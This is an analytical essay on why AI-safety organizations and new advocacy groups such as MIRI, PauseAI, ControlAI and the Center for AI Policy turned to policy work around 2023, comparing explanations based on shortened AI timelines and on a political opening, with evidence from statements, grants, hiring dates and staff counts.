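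Concern about publicity may also have affected which projects received money. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, claims that many other funders are "too PR-sensitive" to support potentially controversial work. A funder that believed time was short could therefore still have refused to pay for a protest group, so its refusal is weak evidence of its views on timelines. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz, a little over 2 percent of a $63.64 million round, for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

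## What established organizations said when they changed course

MIRI's main research program had failed two years before ChatGPT. In 2017 the institute had begun looking for a way to build AI without the usual methods of training neural networks, so that people could understand how the system reasoned. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

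Soares also cited time pressure. He wrote that they had been moving too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI was and how hard they thought alignment was, and that the whole field was "working under a deadline". The timeline explanation rests on the same reasoning, and Soares led the organization that later changed course most sharply.

But in December 2020 he and his colleagues were considering only other kinds of research. They might house several approaches, commit to a new one, or carry ideas from the failed project into future plans. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work and some began new experiments. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and expected to spend a little over $7.4 million, so money was not the obstacle. Its leaders had no main project and believed that time was short, but they still didn't turn to governments.

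### Pessimism without politics

MIRI's leaders then became more openly pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In a post on 1 April 2022, he told readers that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that they should aim to make its failure a little more dignified. Because it was April Fools' Day, some readers wondered whether he was joking. Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's communications, explained with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval that the pessimism was sincere, although the post's title was a joke.

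In these circumstances, Bensinger mainly recommended that people think more clearly, help machine-learning researchers understand the danger, resolve their disagreements, try new approaches to alignment, and build teams that could exploit an unexpected breakthrough. He didn't suggest lobbying governments. A few months later he still thought trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could be doing, even though Yudkowsky and Soares no longer knew of a research direction they wanted to pursue themselves.

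In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky saw little hope in simply not building AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. He argued that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

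Nine months later, in his *TIME* article, Yudkowsky asked governments for much of this. He seems to have changed his mind more about whether it was worth asking for than about what was necessary. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said of the proposal, "I assumed that this concept had no popular support. Maybe I assumed incorrectly." When Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him and seemed to understand the problem, Yudkowsky said no. He was relying on reports that ordinary people were more willing to consider a halt than the people he had been talking to.

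The opening Yudkowsky first noticed was among the public. It may have existed before he noticed it, since he was correcting an assumption he had apparently not tested. Soares began meeting political staff later, in the summer of 2023, and their reactions were a large part of why he suggested to Yudkowsky that the world was ready for a book about the danger.

### The reasons MIRI gave in 2024

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI listed three developments that had led it to prioritize influencing policymakers. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them more worried that someone could build catastrophic AI with few further advances in algorithms. Second, the public and policymakers had responded more reasonably than MIRI expected. Third, machine-learning researchers had begun to take the risk of extinction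 more seriously, especially after Hinton and Bengio spoke out.

MIRI wrote that the situation looked slightly less bleak than a year earlier because the public conversation had changed. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Stewart gave the same two reasons a few months later: more pessimism about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI research.

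If policy only had to be more promising than the alternatives, a small improvement in its prospects could have been enough to move MIRI into policy once it had lost faith in its research. Pessimism about alignment was evidently not sufficient, because MIRI's leaders were pessimistic for more than two years before they made the move. The political opening was the main thing that changed. Pessimism may still have been necessary, since people who believe in their research have less reason to drop it when the public mood changes.

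### What else changed at MIRI

This inference assumes that MIRI's beliefs stayed roughly the same, but its timelines may have shortened. In a September 2021 transcript that MIRI published, Soares estimated an 85 percent chance of AGI by 2070. If the chance were equal every year, that would imply a median of about 18 years, or 2039. In the autumn 2023 poll, the median answer among MIRI's researchers was 9 years, or 2032. The comparison is crude because it sets one person's forecast against a group's, and Soares may not have thought the chance was equal every year. Still, it is consistent with timelines shortening by several years, and GPT-4 could have contributed to that.

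MIRI may also have been slow to change. Its strategy update described several years of reorienting and exploring options. If MIRI lost hope in 2020 and took three years to develop a new strategy, it would have changed course in 2023 with or without ChatGPT. There is some evidence that the change was gradual. In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares spent more time explaining their views in writing, partly because they had fewer research projects worth their time, but they wrote mostly for technical readers. Losing faith in their research seems to have led them to communicate more, and the reception in 2023 seems to have led them to address politicians and the public.

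MIRI also announced new leadership in October 2023, with Malo Bourgon moving from chief operating officer to chief executive and Soares becoming president. The new leadership can't have started the shift toward broad public communication, because Yudkowsky had published the *TIME* article more than six months earlier and MIRI's announcement described the shift as already under way. But a new chief executive might want a new strategy regardless of outside events, so the change in leadership could have made the shift more thorough.

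MIRI's pessimism in 2022 already included a low opinion of its political prospects, since anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how they expect governments and companies to behave. According to Bensinger, Soares had put the chance of success at around 5 percent in 2014. He raised it to 10 percent or more after a conference in Puerto Rico where some of the most important people in AI had seemed cooperative and well informed, then later lowered it, in part because the political situation had deteriorated. A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends less on politics, though a government could also change the timing.

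MIRI's explanation also varied with the audience. In late 2024, after politicians had lost some of their interest, it told potential donors that it had changed course because alignment research was going far too slowly. It mentioned the growing attention to extinction risk only when discussing how easily it might raise money. A reader would conclude from that account alone that the timeline explanation was correct, but might conclude the opposite from Yudkowsky's interview alone.

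Not everyone at MIRI drew the same conclusion from these facts. In a footnote to the strategy update, one staff member agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was best at research. This person expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

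### Asking for more than officials wanted

If the opportunity explanation is right, an organization will take care to keep the access it has gained. MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, chose a riskier approach in the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024, which aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save credibility for later. She replied that many organizations were already doing this, that audiences were tired of ordinary political talk, and that only a blunt message could produce such a drastic measure.

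Duleba accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," she wrote. This is closer to the timeline explanation, under which passing a modest law is no use if it leaves the danger in place. MIRI also had a less ambitious request, an "off switch", the legal and technical arrangements that would let governments and companies stop dangerous AI development later if they decided to.

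Duleba ruled out protests and grassroots campaigning because they didn't suit MIRI's strengths and other groups were making progress with them. MIRI also had only two communications staff at the start of 2024, and Bensinger had done most of that work alone from 2014 until Duleba joined full-time in September 2023. MIRI's leaders therefore changed what they wanted to do well before the organization could do much of it.

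### When losing hope is a belief about timelines

People can lose confidence in alignment research without changing their minds about when AGI will arrive. The research looks hopeless when it needs many more years than remain before AGI, and either estimate may have changed. Suppose a team thinks it needs 15 years and has 20. If a new model convinces the team that AGI is only 9 years away, the team will expect to be 6 years short. If failed experiments instead convince the team that the research needs 60 years, it will expect to be 40 years short with the same timeline as before.

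One way to tell these apart is to ask whether ten more years would restore the team's confidence. In the first example they would, so the team lost hope only because of its beliefs about timelines, and a ten-year pause in AI development would be an excellent policy. In the second example the team would still be 30 years short, so it might want a much longer halt or give up on alignment research altogether.

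In his 2020 statement, Soares referred to both how far off AGI was and how difficult alignment was. Yudkowsky relied more on difficulty. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first critical try, because a failed attempt to align a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone before anyone could learn from the mistake. He treated the time limit as a separate problem, and thought that either problem alone would be extremely hard by historical standards. More years of research might help researchers prepare for the first try, but wouldn't give them a second. He thought that people could solve alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

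His hopes for a halt fit this view. He told Patel that a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he hoped for something like human intelligence enhancement. According to the strategy update, he and Soares both thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should leave it to more intelligent successors. For both of them, a halt would mainly give time for research on enhancing human intelligence.

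Their call for a halt still depended on a belief about timelines. If AGI were certain to be 150 years away, scientists could try to enhance human intelligence while AI research continued. They considered a halt urgent because they thought AGI might be close, and how long it would have to last depended on how hard they thought alignment was.

Losing confidence in alignment research also doesn't explain why someone would go into politics or hope for a political solution. A disappointed researcher could instead try another research program, as MIRI did in 2020, or join an AI company and try to make it more cautious.

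### Preparing for attention before it came

The Center for AI Safety started changing course before the political opening existed. A LessWrong user asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) why the field had not made plans for addressing the public years earlier. One commenter replied that they had expected a flood of interest, so in 2022 they had done much less technical work and spent the time on outreach. The comment also appears in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. Dan H is evidently Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, since he mentions writing Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and asks for donations to the center.

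Hendrycks gave two reasons for his prediction. He expected AI to reach a certain score in 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and thought Google would then see AI as a threat to its search engine. Before ChatGPT, he had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

The first reason is a forecast of AI progress, but not a timeline for transformative AI. Hendrycks was predicting when a large company would become alarmed and other people would start paying attention. He would have had the same reason to prepare if he had thought transformative AI was forty years away.

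He prepared mostly by writing. The center ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and he wrote a paper explaining catastrophic risk to machine-learning researchers. He started an overview of catastrophic risks that winter, and a textbook for non-specialists. He finished *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* months before GPT-4 came out but held it back until then. A reader doubted that this timing mattered much, since an author could publish early and publicize the paper again when events made it relevant.

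Preparing this way can be worthwhile even if the opening is unlikely. Suppose a plain introduction to AI risk does ten times as much good in a year when politicians are looking for one. If its author puts the chance of such a year at 30 percent, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 times its value in a quiet year. The introduction takes months to write, so the author has to decide whether to start before knowing which kind of year it will be. The center published the extinction statement in May 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release, although Hendrycks didn't list it among the projects he had begun early.

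Hendrycks described his prediction only after it had come true, and by then he could easily have remembered being more certain than he was. He was careful about some details, and took no credit for the center's newsletter because it had started in 2023. The projects from 2022 are better evidence than his memory of the party, but some of them were for researchers and would have made sense without any political opening. ThomasW, who worked at the center from its beginning, corrected someone's description of it by writing that its outreach was not only to academics. His comment doesn't establish when the wider outreach began.

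Few others seem to have prepared as he did. In the same discussion, a researcher at an AI company had expected alignment to become mainstream eventually, but was surprised by how suddenly it did. With more warning, the researcher would have wanted the field to prepare more ambitious requests. Another participant defended the lack of preparation, arguing that the field had been tiny, that it was hard to know in advance which policies to propose, and that any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. A third, who had spent years building introductory websites on AI safety, thought the field's leading thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Yudkowsky later questioned a similar assumption.

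### Already in politics

The Future of Life Institute had been doing political work for years before ChatGPT, so neither explanation is needed to explain why it entered policy. It had campaigned against autonomous weapons, and while the European Union was drafting the AI Act, it urged lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI systems. Governments were already discussing both issues. An organization worried about extinction could therefore find some political work worth doing when few officials shared that worry, provided it chose issues on their agenda.

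This suggests that MIRI's view of politics before 2023 came partly from its judgment and temperament, since the two organizations faced the same governments. But MIRI wanted a worldwide halt, which no government was discussing, and it had little experience working for anything smaller.

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in training the most powerful models, which went well beyond adding a category of system to a European law. This larger request does need explaining. The letter's date fits both explanations, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The release was evidence of rapid progress, and it also meant that journalists were already writing about AI.

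## Why new advocacy groups were founded in 2023

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute were long established by 2023, so their new reasons for policy work are hard to separate from their old commitments. Founders of a new group have to explain why it should exist, and often why they are starting it now. At least five groups began pressing governments or the public about catastrophic AI risk that year. The Campaign for AI Safety and PauseAI started in the spring, the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Policy announced themselves in August, and ControlAI followed in October. The two spring founders talked mostly about how fast AI was advancing, while founders of the later three talked more about voters, Congress and the coming summit.

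### Two founders in the spring

Nik Samoylov ran a market research company. In *Campaign for AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he proposed a campaign to warn the public about extinction risk from AI, and wrote that so far it consisted of him and his wife. He wanted laws and treaties to slow AI radically, and far more money for alignment research. He probably wrote the post in spring 2023, since he mentioned that people had recently laughed at a White House press conference when someone asked about Yudkowsky's argument.

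Several readers urged Samoylov to consult people in the field first. He replied that he had "just recently updated on AI" and had believed AGI was nonsense until "a rude shock a couple of weeks ago". The timing roughly fits OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in mid-March, though he didn't name the model. He was also convinced that nobody would solve alignment soon and that only the law could stop companies from building more powerful systems.

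Samoylov is one of the clearest cases for the timeline explanation. He had apparently not worked on AI risk before, and he started a political campaign within weeks of changing his mind about AI. The only political sign he mentioned, the laughter, was discouraging, and he treated it as a reason to campaign. But he gave no year for AGI, either before or after he changed his mind. He went from dismissing the idea to being alarmed by it, which is a bigger change than moving a forecast from 2045 to 2032.

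Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, had known about the subject for years. He was chief executive of Ontola, a Dutch software firm, and had co-founded a platform for online democracy. On 24 May, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that PauseAI was a month old and that Meindertsma had put his job on hold to work on it. Five members had protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office on 23 May. PauseAI gives May as its founding date and calls the protest its first public action.

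In its call for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, especially the European Union, to hold a summit on the dangers of AI and to pause AI development. Sunak and Biden agreed on a summit within weeks, though the five-person protest probably had little influence on their decision.

Meindertsma told Volpicelli that the rate of AI progress scared him most, because alignment wasn't keeping up, and that humanity might face extinction "in a short frame of time". PauseAI supported this in its press release with a failed forecast, stating that the estimate in 2020 was that AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 had done so in March 2023. The 2050 date matches the Metaculus median for "weak AGI" in early 2020. If that was the source, PauseAI exaggerated the error, since the Metaculus question required much more than passing an exam.

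PauseAI started about six weeks after GPT-4's release and nearly five months after ChatGPT's. Volpicelli linked the founding to ChatGPT, but Meindertsma's later account fits GPT-4 better. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he said he had thought about AI safety for about seven years as an interesting problem that "wasn't going to happen in my lifetime". He said that around the launch of GPT-4 he came to feel that it could happen fairly soon, and that he cried every few days for about two months.

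Meindertsma described the change mainly as emotional, although it sounds like a shortened timeline and he did mention that researchers' estimates had dropped quickly. Someone can hold a forecast for years without acting on it, and GPT-4 may have made him take seriously a date he already half believed.

Neither man claimed that officials had asked for his help. Meindertsma had arranged to meet a European Commission official on the day of the protest, but the meeting was postponed, and a year later he complained that politicians weren't even considering the measures he wanted. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter may have mattered more to him. It was published about a month before PauseAI started and had already made the group's central demand respectable. PauseAI cited it in its press release. A more receptive public may therefore have helped even a founder who acted mainly because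 of the speed of AI progress.

### Three groups with an audience in mind

Daniel Colson's think tank, the AI Policy Institute, launched in August 2023. Colson had previously co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and had researched military theory and catastrophic risk. The institute's launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 72 percent of 1,001 American voters surveyed wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The institute called for federal regulation and promised more detailed proposals later.

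In its announcement, the AI Policy Institute argued that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown because most voters wanted one. It conceded that AI still mattered less to voters than other issues. It also wrote that no existing organization both measured and shaped public opinion about AI. The institute called for urgency but didn't estimate when dangerous AI might arrive.

Colson's institute therefore cited measured public support, as the opportunity explanation would predict. But this poll can't have caused him to found the institute, because the institute commissioned it. Colson had presumably decided to go ahead before YouGov questioned voters in July, perhaps because of earlier polls. Public support also depended on which answers people could choose. In a survey by the polling firm Public First, included in a comparison by AI Impacts, one option was to continue at about the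 same pace. Only 33 percent wanted to slow down, while 39 percent chose the same pace and 11 percent wanted to accelerate.

The Center for AI Policy, announced on 28 August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023), sought to influence Congress directly. Thomas Larsen had been a technical AI safety researcher, according to the group's LessWrong announcement, and his legislative director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a lawyer. They proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor hardware and have the power to shut down development in an emergency. They also wanted strict liability for extreme harms, so a developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless.

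The Center for AI Policy wanted to "harness the current energy to pass meaningful legislation this policy window". This is the language of the opportunity explanation, and none of the other four founders stated that explanation so directly. The center distinguished itself from the many organizations that were developing ideas and building influence to use later.

In October Larsen gave a different reason to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American government. He wrote that AI had a significant chance of posing significant threats to national security within 3 to 10 years. He acknowledged that past forecasts had been wrong in both directions, and argued only against being confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. He quoted Hinton saying he had changed his mind, but didn't say whether his own view had changed.

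Larsen thus had both reasons. If he already expected, before ChatGPT, that danger would come within about ten years, the receptive Congress better explains why he went to Washington in 2023. If his timeline had just shortened, the two reasons can't be separated in his case.

According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group formed in October 2023, in the run-up to the Bletchley summit, because the major AI companies were promoting Responsible Scaling Policies. It feared that governments would endorse these voluntary commitments and so let companies keep building more powerful models. Its website at first named nobody, but later listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, as director. The group rented a truck that drove around Parliament Square in London, playing clips of prominent AI figures describing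 how badly things could go.

The opportunity explanation fits ControlAI, but in a less hopeful form. The group acted because governments were about to make a decision and it expected them to listen to the wrong people. ControlAI lists among its achievements that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies. That claim is hard to judge without knowing whether the governments had ever intended to endorse them.

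ControlAI also used polling from the start. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a survey by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60 percent of respondents in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

### Reasons given then and later

The table separates what founders and their groups said in 2023 from what they said later. ControlAI's account of its own founding is in the right-hand column, with the later statements, because the page it comes from mentions a campaign that began in 2025.

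| Reason | Given in 2023 | Given later |
|---|---|---|
| **Time is short** | **PauseAI:** extinction possible "in a short frame of time". **Campaign for AI Safety:** the founder's "rude shock" about AGI. **Center for AI Policy:** threats within 3 to 10 years (two months after its announcement). | **PauseAI (2024):** it could happen in the founder's lifetime. **ControlAI:** superintelligence could arrive within a few years. |
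| **The public is ready** | **AI Policy Institute:** 72 percent want to slow AI. **PauseAI:** more than 60 percent of Americans support a pause. **ControlAI:** 60 percent in Britain support a ban. | **PauseAI (2024):** the public is more worried than the founder had expected. |
| **Policymakers are asking** | **Center for AI Policy** came closest, with "this policy window". | None. |
| **Nobody else is doing it** | **AI Policy Institute:** no organization both measures and shapes opinion. **Center for AI Policy:** others are saving their influence for later. | **PauseAI:** politicians have no voters who care about extinction risk. **ControlAI:** experts haven't warned politicians plainly. |
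| **Other** | **Campaign for AI Safety:** the public doesn't understand the danger. **PauseAI:** companies won't stop voluntarily. | **ControlAI:** to stop the summit from endorsing companies' own policies. |

No founder reported that a politician had asked for such a group. The senators who held hearings and the staffers who met Akash wanted information about AI, which doesn't mean that anyone in government wanted a protest movement or a lobby for emergency shutdown powers. Founders mostly described an opening with the public, or an upcoming decision they hoped to influence.

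The claim that nobody else was doing the work can't by itself explain why new groups were founded in 2023, because hardly anyone was polling voters about AI extinction in 2019 either. The gap became a reason to start a group only when filling it seemed urgent, which shorter timelines would explain, or useful, which a political opening would explain.

The founders' reasons shifted from speed in the spring to audiences in the autumn, which matches the order of events. Samoylov and Meindertsma started before or around the time of the first Senate hearing, while Colson, Larsen and Miotti could see hearings, polls or a scheduled summit. But five groups are too few to establish a pattern, and they were also different kinds of groups. The spring groups relied on volunteers, while the Center for AI Policy was trying to hire staff.

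### A group that was already there

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation directed by Otto Barten, tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public debate. It started in 2021, before both ChatGPT and the political opening of 2023, so neither was necessary for someone to start a public-facing group. Barten could reasonably have thought that the public needed to be told about a danger it knew nothing about, whether or not any politician was interested.

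The observatory's activity in 2023 is more useful for comparing the explanations. One of its employees, Ruben Dieleman, joined the Brussels protest in May. Later that year Barten and Meindertsma argued together for a pause, and began with signs of official recognition. The UN secretary-general had echoed the extinction statement, and the British prime minister was putting £100 million into AI safety research. They expected other leaders to follow.

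The observatory, which had existed for two years, was now working alongside a protest movement and citing statements by heads of government. This looks like a response to the political opening, but it could equally reflect shorter timelines within the organization, since a pause is worth demanding only if dangerous systems might be close. Either way, its example shows that some of the new activity in 2023 came from people who already wanted to do it and now had more allies.

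### The founders who left no record

These five groups left enough evidence to study, but they may not represent everyone who tried to start one. Suppose twenty people tried in 2023, ten because they thought time was short and ten because they thought politicians would listen. If two of the first ten and six of the second found enough money or attention to leave a record, someone reading the records would conclude that three quarters of founders were responding to the political opening, when only half were.

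The bias could also run the other way. A frightening message may attract volunteers and journalists more easily than a careful plan for legislation, and volunteers can keep a group running with almost no money. Samoylov's *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* reports that the campaign had $2,073.24 in its account and was spending more than that each week. Even so, it was testing messages in surveys and running a radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, and its new online workspace had more than 160 members. One commenter on the update thought there were only a few months left to secure a pause if humanity wanted a 90 percent chance of survival.

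That campaign soon took up ordinary policy work as well. Samoylov's *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* reports that volunteers had answered a request for information about AI models from the Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator. Samoylov had started the campaign because of a shock about AI, but what he did next depended partly on what governments were asking. Anyone who first noticed the group at that stage might have thought it was founded because of the political opening.

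Founders also tell these stories to recruit people and raise money. Samoylov's post asked readers to join him, and Larsen's announcement advertised jobs and asked for donations. Donors want to hear that their money can achieve something now, which gives founders a reason to emphasize a policy window. A government committee has more reason to ask how soon the danger might arrive, and Larsen gave one his estimate of 3 to 10 years. He may have believed in both the policy window and the short timeline all along, and chosen the one that suited his readers.

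Samoylov's admission that he had only just changed his mind is more credible because he made it to skeptical readers who were already warning him against acting hastily, and it gave them another reason to doubt him.

Later accounts also depend on memory. Meindertsma recalled on Clearer Thinking that seven people had attended the first protest, but Volpicelli had counted five. That error is minor, but a founder could just as easily misremember which model frightened him, or when. While defending ControlAI against a critic, Miotti listed public warnings he and his colleagues had made since 2023. The list includes an article he wrote for *TIME* that year on the need for international coordination against extinction risk. It is good evidence that he was already worried, but weak evidence of why he started a new group in October.

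### By late 2026

The Center for AI Policy had largely shut down. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* reports that the group stopped working with Congress in mid-2025 for lack of funds, though it still reviewed legislation and ran a network of advocates. The wiki's checking system marks the entry as unverifiable, but the account is plausible because the center had described itself as short of money in its first announcement.

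The later history of two of the others is less clear. The Campaign for AI Safety was still paying for billboards in London in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The AI Policy Institute had published several poll results by that autumn.

PauseAI became an international movement with national chapters, but it stayed small. It put its total resources since 2023 at $600,000, well under half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for PauseAI Global in its 2026 round. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people who really understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Maxime Fournes, the movement's new chief executive in 2026, urged members of the European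 Parliament to support a pause in developing superintelligence. One member told PauseAI that she agreed but couldn't act without public support.

ControlAI grew into a professional lobbying organization. It employed 9 to 15 people during 2025 and early 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its campaign statement. About half of the politicians it met who hadn't already supported the cause later signed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the rate might fall as the group approaches the rest.

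By then its leaders were asking for much more money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimated that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million a chance of about 30 percent. They based their optimism partly on Canada, where a single employee with no policy experience had briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

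After more than 300 meetings, and three years after ChatGPT, Miotti and colleagues also reported that most of the lawmakers they met had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them. ControlAI had evidently not been waiting for politicians to raise the subject. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in 2026, Miotti argued from the speed of AI progress, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as evidence that AI was advancing beyond anyone's ability to control it. By November he was announcing the first American bill to ban superintelligent AI.

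## Dates of hiring, grants and new organizations

Founders and funders can misremember their reasons or give the one that suits an audience, but the dates of hires and grants are harder to misstate. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, gave some useful dates in October 2023, when a reader asked why his team was hiring then and not earlier.

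In an Open Philanthropy question-and-answer session, he said that for a few years he had been very unsure what the team's strategy should be. Its priorities kept changing, and he didn't want to hire people into roles that might disappear. By 2022 there was "an insane amount of stuff to do", he had time for almost none of it, and he felt forced to hire despite the risk. The team hired three people in two or so private rounds before the public round of autumn 2023. He called the delay a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021 at the latest.

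ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, almost certainly after the pressure he described began, so it didn't create the need for more policy staff at the field's largest funder. His account gives little direct support to either explanation, because he didn't say that AI seemed closer or that officials were asking for help. The field also had more money that year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, and more projects probably meant more work for every grantmaker.

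### Delays between a decision and its date

Open Philanthropy's hiring often took two to three months from the day a candidate applied. Before that, someone had to define the job and find applicants, and afterwards the new employee might have to leave another job. One member of the governance team started in June 2023, at least five months after Muehlhauser felt he had to hire. On a chart of start dates, that hire would look like a response to the Senate hearing in May.

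Grants have similar delays. Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, before the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. Staff presumably began looking into these grants weeks or months earlier. Karnofsky's pause on most new commitments, from November 2022 to January 2023, probably also delayed some grants from 2022 to 2023. A rise in grants between those years could therefore make ChatGPT's effect look larger than it was.

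If a director decided in January 2023, because of ChatGPT, to hire a policy specialist, and hiring took six months, the specialist would start in July. So professional hires in the first half of 2023 are better evidence of what organizations wanted in 2022, while later hires could well be responses to the political opening. Volunteer groups can move much faster. PauseAI, for example, started about six weeks after GPT-4's release.

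Open Philanthropy's public hiring round had more than 20 positions. Muehlhauser said the expansion was more gradual than it looked, because several teams that were already hiring had combined their searches to save work. By late October, about 100 people had applied to the governance team and about 50 to the technical safety team. This is only weak evidence that people preferred policy, since AI companies were offering technical researchers much higher salaries.

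### The policy field before ChatGPT

Muehlhauser's team had been funding a small policy field for years. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists scholarships, advice on AI policy careers and support for GovAI. Other grants paid for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University to train and advise governments. Open Philanthropy had helped found CSET in 2019 with $55 million over five years.

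Open Philanthropy wanted these organizations to advise on issues likely to matter for transformative AI, "such as great power technology competition". This subject was practical because American officials who would have had little patience for a briefing on human extinction were keen to hear about China's chip industry. An expert who helped them with that could build a reputation in government before raising more unusual concerns.

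The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was receptive to them. Congress created it in 2018, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to spend far more on AI and tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. It was mainly concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China, but it also discussed how to test AI systems and make them reliable.

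On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing concerns that included China's military modernization and human rights abuses. People could support these rules without worrying about losing control of AI. But the rules were a major national policy that treated computing power as something a government could control, and many proposals for governing dangerous AI depend on the same idea. For example, a regulator that wanted to license large training runs would need to know who had enough chips for one.

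The export controls were an earlier political opening, though a narrower one than the opening in 2023, so part of the growth before ChatGPT could have been a response to politics. But they came too late in 2022 to explain much of Muehlhauser's workload that year. It is also hard to tell how much the organizations he funded contributed to the rules, since rivalry with China gave the government enough reason to act.

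This early work was largely preparation, which the opportunity explanation allows for before an opening. A funder that expected transformative AI within five years might have spent more on lobbying. But Open Philanthropy must already have seen some value in political work by 2019, since a funder with long timelines and little hope of influencing governments would hardly have spent $55 million on a policy center.

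### Three ways to count the staff

The rough headcount of AI safety staff combines two separate estimates and shows non-technical posts rising from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025. For the earlier estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* listed organizations in September 2022 and used staff pages, publications and LinkedIn to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. The non-technical estimates added up to 86 (range 41 to 203), rounded to 100. One reader thought the true number was nearer 55.

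Going from 100 posts to 500 in three years requires growth of about 71 percent a year. The author's analysis of the 2025 data found roughly 30 percent a year, which would have turned 100 posts into only about 220. The two rates conflict because the totals of 100 and 500 don't form a single series. Growth in the 2025 data does speed up around 2023, but a straight line starting in 2010 also fits well.

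The 2025 list is broader, with 128 posts at organizations that existed by 2022 but were missing from the earlier non-technical list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. It also uses a different method for past years, counting each organization at its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so GovAI appears with 40 people as early as 2018. The curve therefore rises only when a new organization appears and does not show growth within existing organizations.

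| Way of counting, 2022 to 2025 | Non-technical posts | Technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two published totals | 100 to 500 (5 times) | 300 to 600 (2 times) |
| Groups on both lists and still open in 2025 | 76 to 166 (2.2 times) | 167 to 233 (1.4 times) |
| The 2025 list alone, using founding dates | 294 to 489 (1.7 times) | about 400 to 610 (1.5 times) |

Non-technical work grew faster on all three measures, but the difference ranges from very large to slight. The second row is probably the fairest test of whether existing organizations expanded their policy work, because it compares the same groups at two dates. One Cambridge institute in that row grows from 4 people to 25, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the 25 were relevant. With that correction, the non-technical groups' total staff still nearly doubled.

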